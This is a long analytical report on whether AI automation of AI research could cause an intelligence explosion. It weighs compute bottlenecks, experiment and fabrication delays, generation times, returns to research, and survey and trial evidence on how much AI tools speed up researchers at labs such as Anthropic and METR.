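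The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) instead separates out research quality, with one variable for coding labour, another for the computing used in experiments, and a third for research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Coding labour gets a parallel penalty of about 0.5, but taste directly multiplies the value of experiments, so better taste, like greater speed, does not suffer from duplication. The model's developers expect taste to be the main driver of any software explosion, because extra coders soon run short of computing for experiments. They also say that data support only some of the model's numbers and the rest are intuitive guesses.

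*TasteVal* (2026) later measured one of them by comparing the experimental taste of AI systems with that of human experts. It finds that taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, had used parameters that imply a doubling about every 8 points. With the new figure and assumptions about the parts of taste that *TasteVal* did not measure, the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate rises from 51% to 88%.

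## Delays that faster thinking does not remove

Researchers who think ten times as fast make progress ten times as fast only if everything else they need speeds up too. But chemical reactions still take just as long, and astronomers still have to wait for nightfall to use their telescopes.

Suppose that thinking takes 60% of a project's calendar time, and that waiting for experiments, deliveries and machines takes the other 40%. If the researchers become ten times as fast, the thinking shrinks to 6% of the original time and the whole project takes 46%, so it goes 2.2 times as fast. Infinitely fast researchers would still have to wait out the 40%, so the project can never go more than 2.5 times as fast. With s for the fraction of time spent thinking and v for researcher speed,

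speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/v).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can run only partly in parallel.

| Time spent thinking | Speed-up if v = 10 | Speed-up if v = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Increasing thinking speed from ten times human speed to a thousand times barely shortens a project unless thinking takes up nearly all of its time. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, AI tools already make engineering at AI companies about 1.6 times as fast, but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one input among several. The formula gives a speed-up in this range if engineering takes about 40% of the time.

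### Chip generations with a fixed delay

In Yudkowsky's thought experiment about Moore's law, engineers who run on their own chips get through infinitely many generations in three years. They could not do so if each generation also needed a fixed time in the factory. Suppose, for illustration, that the first generation takes 18 months of thinking, each new generation doubles the engineers' speed, and fabrication always takes 6 months.

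| Generation | Thinking, months | Fabrication, months | Total for the generation | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 6 | 8.25 | 57.75 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 6 | 6.04 | 96 |

Ten generations of chips take 8 years, compared with 20 if engineers stayed at human speed and just under 3 if they never had to wait for a factory. As the time per generation approaches 6 months, the rate of improvement approaches fourfold a year, up from 41%. This is much faster, but it is still ordinary exponential growth, with no singularity. If computer prices halved every six months, Hanson's formula would give economic growth of 167% a year after machines replace workers, compared with 45% if prices kept falling at their historical rate.

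The long-run pace depends only on the delay. If fabrication took 12 months, chips would eventually double once a year, however fast the engineers became.

Six months is an optimistic estimate for anything that needs a new factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. New manufacturing processes can take far longer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on current chips. Researchers demonstrated it in the 1980s, but chipmakers did not use it for mass production until about 2019. Ord also counts designing a successor to EUV among the tasks that take decades.

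These totals include a lot of time spent on human thinking and negotiation, which fast engineers would shorten. The waiting time that would remain is much harder to estimate.

### Generation time

Ord studies such delays in general, focusing on the generation time, which is how long each cycle of AI improvement takes.

Real feedback comes in steps, but most growth models treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped produce the next. For example, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the noise gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back. A continuous equation describes this well enough because the steps are so short, but in AI research a step may take months or years.

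The difference matters for explosive growth. In the equation dx/dt = x², x starts at 1 and becomes infinite after one unit of time. If the same gain of x² instead arrives only once per unit of time, x is 2 after one unit, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five units, 3,263,442. It will still overtake any exponential, because its growth rate rises without limit. But x never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of steps fit in before any given date and each step adds a finite amount.

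Ord proves that a process of this kind has a singularity if and only if it meets two conditions. Its generation times must shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the technology must eventually pass every finite level. Even enormous gains in each generation cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

He gives an example on each side of the line:

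- **No singularity:** The nth trip takes 1/n units of time, and each trip multiplies the technology level A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within 2.1 units of time. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many trips would take forever.
- **Singularity:** The nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 units, which is only slightly less, and adds just 1/n to A. All the trips together take about 100.6 units of time, and the additions have no upper limit, so A becomes infinite at that point.

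In practice, the first process is far more explosive. The second has gained only about 516 by time 100, just before its singularity, while the first gains more than that within two units of time. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast its technology improves.

Growth rates can keep rising without leading to a singularity. If an AI system's abilities grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continues, they eventually outgrow any exponential but remain finite at every date. Ord expects something like this to be the usual case, because he thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops already take only seconds, such as an AI system redesigning its own scaffold (the software that gives it tools and instructions). But repeated changes to the scaffold soon stop helping if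 the model inside it stays the same.

If each trip around the loop multiplies ability by a constant factor, Ord's argument suggests four phases. Progress is exponential while humans do the research. Its growth rate then rises as AI systems shorten the loop. When the loop cannot get any shorter, the growth rate levels off and progress is exponential again, but faster than before. The growth rate then falls as the technology approaches its limits. The chip example goes through the second and third phases.

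Ord is not reassured by this, because a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

### Computing for experiments

Much of the waiting in AI research is for computers. To test a new training method, researchers usually have to train a model with it. If they think faster, they can plan the test sooner, but the chips take just as long to run it.

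Extra thinking may still help, since researchers can choose experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. How much it can help depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing. Suppose the two are equally important at the start, so that 1% more of either raises research effort by 0.5%, and that computing then stays fixed while thinking grows without limit.

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible increase in research effort |
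|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.7 | 5-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The partial speed-up formula corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an elasticity of 0.83 and also finds a limit, in this case a speed-up of about 30-fold, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Small errors in the elasticity therefore change the result greatly.

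In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI laboratories can substitute research labor for computing. They used 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, computing and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so the estimate depends on how much more computing per employee the laboratories used in response.

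When Whitfill and Wu measure computing by its raw quantity, they estimate an elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing of 2.58, which would mean that more thinking could largely make up for a shortage of chips. But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best current ones, and those models keep growing. In an alternative version, Whitfill and Wu therefore measure computing by how many experiments of that size a laboratory can run, and the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

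The two answers conflict because they rest on opposite price trends. Laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on computing. The price of a unit of computing was falling, which implies that they were substituting computing for staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one full-size experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, laboratories were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, so they probably couldn't do without it.

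The data are too weak to decide between these accounts. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing used in experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would not change either estimate. But if the ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because the assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant. The first estimate is also uncertain. It falls from above 1 to 0.89 when computing prices are calculated another way, though this is within the margin of error.

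Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They propose an experiment in which laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI systems as the researchers, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

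For now, modellers have to assume whether limited computing holds back algorithmic progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Tadepalli's model leaves out limits on computing for experiments, so its conditions for an explosion apply only where the supply of chips for experiments does not constrain research.

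Laboratories use a great deal of computing to find out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total spending on research computing with the cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Spending on research computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
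| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the spending paid for experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. Experiments are therefore expensive, but this doesn't show that researchers need so many of them. Laboratories may run so many partly because they can buy computing more easily than they can hire people who know which experiments to skip.

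AI systems that do research also need the same chips as experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Training each new model

Many algorithmic improvements have no use until a laboratory trains a new model with them. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the training time for a leading model at about three months and estimates how much retraining would slow AI systems that improve their own software.

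The calculation starts from a rough estimate that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of software research doubles. To make the whole loop twice as fast, the laboratory must also halve its training time. It can do this by using a sixth doubling to train an equally good model with half the computation, instead of a better model with the same computation. Acceleration then takes only about 20% longer, if the laboratory can spread its training over enough chips.

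A second calculation in the same research note gives a much longer delay because it assumes that AI systems take over the research suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. Software efficiency then reaches infinity in the equations after about 16 months instead of 5. If training takes only 30 days at the start, retraining roughly doubles the time. The delay therefore depends on how much laboratories have shortened their training runs before the AI systems take over. Better prompts, tools and ways of running a model avoid this delay because they don't require retraining.

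Until recently, training runs were getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, a limit that the trend would reach around 2027. A laboratory that starts a very long run is committed to the algorithms and chips it has on the first day, and would do better to start later with improved ones.

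In a simple version of this reasoning, the longest worthwhile training run is one divided by the combined yearly growth rate of algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which gives a combined continuous growth rate of about 140% a year and a limit of 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the limit would fall to about one month. Faster research would thus give laboratories a reason to shorten their runs, but researchers who think a thousand times as fast as people would still experience a one-month run as 83 years.

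### How far the delays could shrink

Yudkowsky thought that waiting limits research less than it seems to. He reasoned that because most laboratories close at night so their researchers can sleep, they must be limited more by thinking than by instruments. He accepted that some fields are different. Astronomers, for example, schedule every minute of telescope time, and thinking twice as fast would not give them any more of it.

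The observation is a good one, but it supports only a moderate speed-up. A laboratory that is open for 40 hours a week could use its instruments for 168, so researchers could become about four times as productive before the instruments were always busy. After that, instrument time would limit the laboratory, as it does an observatory. Chip factories and the large computers that AI laboratories use already run day and night, although Denain and Wu point out that failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs leave research machines partly idle.

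Yudkowsky also argued that investment moves to whatever is slowest. Nobody has had much reason to build faster laboratory robots while human brains have limited the speed of research. If thinking became very fast, faster instruments would be worth far more, and people or AI systems would build them.

The supply of computing also takes time to grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But new computing capacity worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years and a thousandfold increase takes seven and a half. One laboratory can grow faster for a while by taking a larger share of the supply, but the laboratories can't all do this at once.

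Yudkowsky recognized that building instruments takes longer than rewriting software, and he compared this difficulty to the delayed neutrons in a nuclear reactor. A small part of a process can set the pace of the whole if the rest can't continue without it. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. The reaction could not sustain itself without them, so its intensity doubled only every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

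Better researchers may also need fewer experiments. Yudkowsky suggested picturing a fast AI system as a civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, extracting everything it could from each result. In AI research, the size of the experiments matters a great deal. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, sees whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones as a key point of dispute. If a laboratory can predict the outcome of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model, but it doesn't affect the conditions for an explosion if it stays constant, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

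Yudkowsky used protein structure prediction as his example of what pure thought might achieve. He argued in 2013 that if this was possible, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem in 2020, after training on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined by experiment. It has spared biologists many new experiments. Molecular nanotechnology has not followed, although AlphaFold is a specialised program and not the fast general researcher Yudkowsky had in mind.

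## Progress in software when hardware stays fixed

Better algorithms make machine labour cheaper on the chips that an AI company already owns. Suppose that a chip costs $10 an hour and runs one AI worker. If a new algorithm does the same work with a third of the computation, the chip can run three workers at $3.33 an hour each. The price of the chip hasn't changed, so a model that includes only hardware prices leaves out this fall in the cost of labour. If Q is hardware quality and S is software efficiency, the cost of machine labour is proportional to 1/(Q × S).

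Software accounts for most of the recent fall in this cost. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied what users pay to run AI models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Tadepalli reports their results as showing that, each year, hardware delivered about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar and better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.2. Together, these gains cut the cost of the same work to about a quarter each year, with software accounting for four fifths of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

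Leaving out software progress greatly lowers the growth rate in Hanson's formula. If computer prices fall only as fast as hardware improves in these data, growth after machines replace workers is 35% a year. If better software also lowers the cost of machine workers, growth is about 160% a year. The calculation still takes both trends as given from outside the model, and nobody knows whether the software trend could last that long.

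### How fast software improves

Software efficiency covers both the computation needed to train a model to a given level and the computation needed to run it afterwards. Efficiency in running models determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support, but most of the evidence concerns training.

The usual historical benchmark is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. Both studies cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Anson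 Ho (2026), in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, estimate gains from all stages of development.

| Estimate | What improves | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | running a model at a fixed score | 3.2-fold |
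| Whitfill and colleagues | all stages | 3.5-fold |
| Ho | all stages | 10-fold |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | hardware, computing per dollar | 1.3-fold |

All the software estimates exceed the hardware figure but are far less certain. Whitfill and colleagues' 95% interval runs from a twofold to a 37-fold gain each year. The main problem is that hardly anyone outside the leading companies knows how much computation recent models took to train.

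In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities, though he still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records. Our World in Data lists an estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 operations, so the disclosure doesn't give a yearly rate of software progress.

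Kaplan's data also show why estimates based on pretraining may be too low. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The higher scores came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Pretraining measures can also improve faster than capabilities. Radar Digital reports an estimate by METR that OpenAI's pretraining measure has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, with no matching acceleration in what its models can do.

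### The software loop

Suppose that AI systems do all software research on a fixed stock of chips. Twice the software efficiency lets the chips run twice as many researchers, so research effort is proportional to S, and the research production function becomes

dS/dt ∝ S^(1+λ−β).

Software progress sustains its own acceleration only if the ratio λ/β, often called the return to research, is above 1. The same condition applies when AI systems design the chips they run on.

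To see how much the ratio matters, suppose λ is 0.6 and software efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year.

| λ/β | First doubling | 1,024-fold improvement | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.0 months | 11.1 years | none |
| 1 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years | none |
| 1.2 | 7.3 months | 4.6 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.9 | 6.9 months | 2.8 years | 3.2 years |

The first doubling takes between seven and eight months in every row, so it would be hard to tell from early progress which case applied. The calculation also assumes that better software allows more copies to run. If it made each researcher faster instead, progress would accelerate in all four rows, because β is below 1 in each.

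Published estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three fields of AI research. Tadepalli lists an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess, with an interval from about 0.5 to 1.1.

Self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much progress each increase in research effort brings. For chips, the ratio of progress to growth in effort is about 5, with effort growing 7% a year. AI companies have roughly tripled software efficiency each year, but their research effort has also grown two- or threefold a year. So although software improves much faster than chips, its feedback seems to be weaker and may be barely enough to sustain acceleration.

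### How strong the loop is now

AI systems do not yet do all the research, so the strength of today's loop also depends on how much better models help researchers. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for acceleration as a product of three numbers:

- the return to research, which is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
- the proportional rise in research effort when AI becomes slightly more capable
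- the rise in capability when software becomes slightly more efficient.

If the product is above 1, an improvement in software leads to enough extra research to make the next one arrive sooner.

They set the first number at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to triple each year. For the third, they measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen by about 6.5 points whenever training computation grew by a factor of 2.7 (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale). They assume that a gain in software efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in computation, so doubling software efficiency adds 4.5 points.

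With no way to measure the second number, the paper instead calculates the value needed to reach the threshold, which is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison with reality using a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. They assume that the gain was zero in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, so a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency increases research effort by only about half, and progress slows without outside inputs such as more staff or chips.

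Several steps in this calculation are weak, and their errors don't all push the estimate in the same direction. The survey answers are probably too high, and they describe engineers' own tasks. If human work accounts for only half of research effort, making that work four times as productive only doubles the total, a gain of about 4% per point. But the 9% is an average over more than a year. If the whole gain came with the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that each additional point has become more valuable.

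The return to research is just as uncertain. The figure for software progress comes from models released up to 2023, and companies don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. If research effort triples each year, using one of the other estimates of software progress changes the threshold a great deal.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
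|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With Ho's tenfold estimate, the same 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. That combination probably overstates the return, because research effort has also grown faster since companies began to run large numbers of AI agents. Still, one can't tell from these data whether the industry is above or below the threshold.

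Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the second number, based on what companies spend. If a better model is worth some number of extra copies of the old one, its effect on research depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Using older data, they estimate that a gain of one index point is worth roughly 15–30% more copies. To reach the threshold, at least half of research spending, and perhaps nearly all of it, would then have to go to running AI researchers. No company has published this share, and the older data may understate what a better model is worth in research.

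Running more copies of an AI system may add little progress on some problems. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% gain.

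### Why efficiency and capability must both improve

Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate as AI systems took over more research tasks, with the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed. The answer depends on both AI's capability (the share of tasks it can do) and its efficiency (its output per unit of computing on those tasks). In the main calculation, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61.

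Progress is limited both by the share of research tasks AI can do and by the amount of AI labour the chips can supply. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If AI can do every task but the chips supply only as much labour as the human staff, research output at most doubles, and further gains in capability cannot raise it.

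Each kind of progress has its own return to research, and both returns must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates into a gain of 2.5-fold a year, giving half the weight to the data on running costs. Research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. The return is the ratio of these growth rates on a logarithmic scale, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Doubling cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 that the loop needs.

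Capability is harder to observe, since nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Tadepalli then estimates how much work consists of longer tasks. In the main calculation, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

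Only 15 of the 96 tasks behind that estimate took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can take months. With a lower cutoff of one hour, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over only about 30% of the remaining work. The return would then fall to about 1.4, still above 1.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the uncertain ranges. Progress accelerated in 49% of them. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't, in 7% only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7% neither did. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on which published estimates are used and how they are weighted.

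The simulations suggest that the rate of efficiency progress is the most useful input to measure. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress accelerated, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

### Why the two calculations differ

The two papers almost agree on the return to research, at 1 and 1.07. They differ mainly in how much of the research they assume AI does. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop at today's level of automation. Multiplying their three numbers, with 9% as the second, gives 0.56, so a 1% gain in software efficiency now leads to about 0.56% more of the progress needed to sustain it. Tadepalli calculates the loop's strength once AI does nearly all the tasks. Research effort then eventually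 grows in proportion to efficiency, and the strength of the loop approaches 1.07. Both papers could therefore be right, with progress falling short of self-sustaining acceleration today and reaching it after more automation.

Chan and colleagues similarly think that productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close to it. That is plausible if the value of each capability gain keeps rising, but the long-run figure of 1.07 leaves almost no margin for error.

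They also count research effort differently. Cunningham and colleagues include computing for experiments, while Tadepalli's main estimate counts only staff. When Tadepalli adds computing for experiments, research effort grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year, and the efficiency return falls from 1.07 to 0.80. The loop would then fade in the long run as well. Even 0.80 may be too high if limited computing for experiments holds back research, because past progress came while the supply of computing was growing quickly.

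### Algorithms that need larger training runs

A fixed stock of chips could also limit software progress by making new algorithms less useful. Many innovations help large models much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a new design saves only a tenth of the computation in a training run of 10^20 operations, but three quarters in a run of 10^25.

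Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and found that most of it came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Those changes contributed a factor of 2,700. The remaining factor of 2.6 amounts to 9% a year, which is slower than the improvement in hardware. If only this remaining part continued on fixed computing, Tadepalli's efficiency return would be about 0.1 and there would be no explosion. The main estimate gives the 9% figure a weight of one sixth. Without it, the return would be 1.26 instead of 1.07.

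Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which

capability = min(S, T) × T,

where T is the computation used for training. With T at 100, raising S from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising S further, even to a million, adds nothing until the laboratory can afford larger training runs. In this case AI researchers could discover excellent algorithms very quickly and still have to wait for chips.

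The wait would depend more on the number of chips than on their price. Our World in Data reports that the training computation of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Hardware that improves 1.3-fold a year explains only a small part of that growth, and most of the rest came from larger budgets and longer training runs. A model that takes the price of computers as given would therefore also omit this link between software and hardware, unless it included the number of chips AI companies buy.

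Scale can also bias the estimated return to research. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and matching the 2026 model with the old algorithms would have taken 10^26. The new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient, but some of that gain appeared only because the training run was larger. Davidson proposes testing the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations, where they might match what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10^25. The relevant gain when hardware is fixed would then be 2.5-fold.

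Davidson expects the correction to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and training runs don't grow much in that time. But in this invented example, the return to research falls by about a quarter. That cut would reduce Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 to about 0.8. Because the estimate is so close to 1, even a modest correction could decide the outcome.

The record may also make algorithms look more dependent on scale than they must be. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies had little reason to look for methods suited to small training runs while they expected larger ones every year. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would search for different algorithms, as university laboratories with little computing already do to some extent. Kaplan's disclosure partly supports this, since Anthropic advanced the frontier with models that were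 not especially large by 2026 standards. But those models still used vastly more computation than anything in the small-scale experiments, so they can't show how far software would improve if training runs stopped growing. Davidson's test could show this if companies repeated it with each new generation of algorithms and published the results.

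## How much AI speeds up research so far

AI companies publish many figures on how much AI helps their researchers. In 2026, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in its researchers' output. It also reported eight times as much code per engineer, and later 45 times as much, and said that its Claude models led about a quarter of its research. These figures measure different things, and none of them is the growth rate that a research production function requires.

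### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them writing code. An AI tool makes coding four times as fast, so the code takes 4 hours and the whole week's work takes 28. The researcher can now do about 1.43 times as much work in a 40-hour week (40/28).

The laboratory's progress speeds up by less, because experiments need computing and the laboratory has no more chips than before. With the exponent of 0.55 that Kwa uses, research speeds up by about 22%. Software efficiency that used to triple every year would then rise about 3.8-fold a year.

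If the tool writes 90% of the code, one can also say that AI does 36% of the research, measured by the hours the work used to take.

| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Speed on a coding task | 4 times as fast |
| Output per researcher | 1.43 times as much |
| Share of research done by AI | 36% |
| Speed of overall progress | 1.22 times as fast |

A company could truthfully report any of these numbers as its gain from AI, but only the speed of overall progress belongs in the research production function, as a change in the growth of S or Q. Diminishing returns make even that gain fade unless research effort keeps rising faster than before.

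The gap between the numbers depends on how much of the researcher's work AI speeds up. If AI made all of it four times as fast, output would quadruple and progress would be about 2.1 times as fast.

### Trials and surveys

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

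The tools have improved so much that the slowdown no longer applies. The developers' mistaken belief still matters, because many later figures rely on people's own estimates. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by about 50%. If people who report a fourfold gain overstate it by the same proportion, their actual gain is about 2.7-fold.

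METR began a follow-up trial later in 2025. Developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both margins of error included zero. By then, many developers disliked working without AI, so some declined to take part and others didn't submit tasks they wanted to use AI for. The trial therefore probably missed many of the cases where AI helped most.

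Researchers at METR have also tried to estimate the gains using records of ordinary work. A February 2026 analysis in METR's *Notes* covers 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using a coding agent. Such records can give an upper bound on the gain, because people tend to give agents the tasks that agents do well, including some they would otherwise have skipped.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers in METR's May 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If these figures describe total output per researcher, the same exponent implies that progress is 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast.

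Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (2026), describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as with no AI at all. The question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, which sensibly leaves out extra work of little value. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases.

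In the system card it published with Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic also reported asking staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Four of 18 respondents thought it could after three months of work on its tools and instructions. Most, then, did not expect it to do a beginner's whole job, even though it helped them a great deal.

### Counting code

Code is easier to count than research output. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day into the company's shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025.

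By the third quarter, code contributed per engineer per day at Anthropic had reached more than 45 times the 2024 level, and in September Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports these figures from a securities filing. If Anthropic counted code the same way both times, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Research is unlikely to have sped up by nearly that much.

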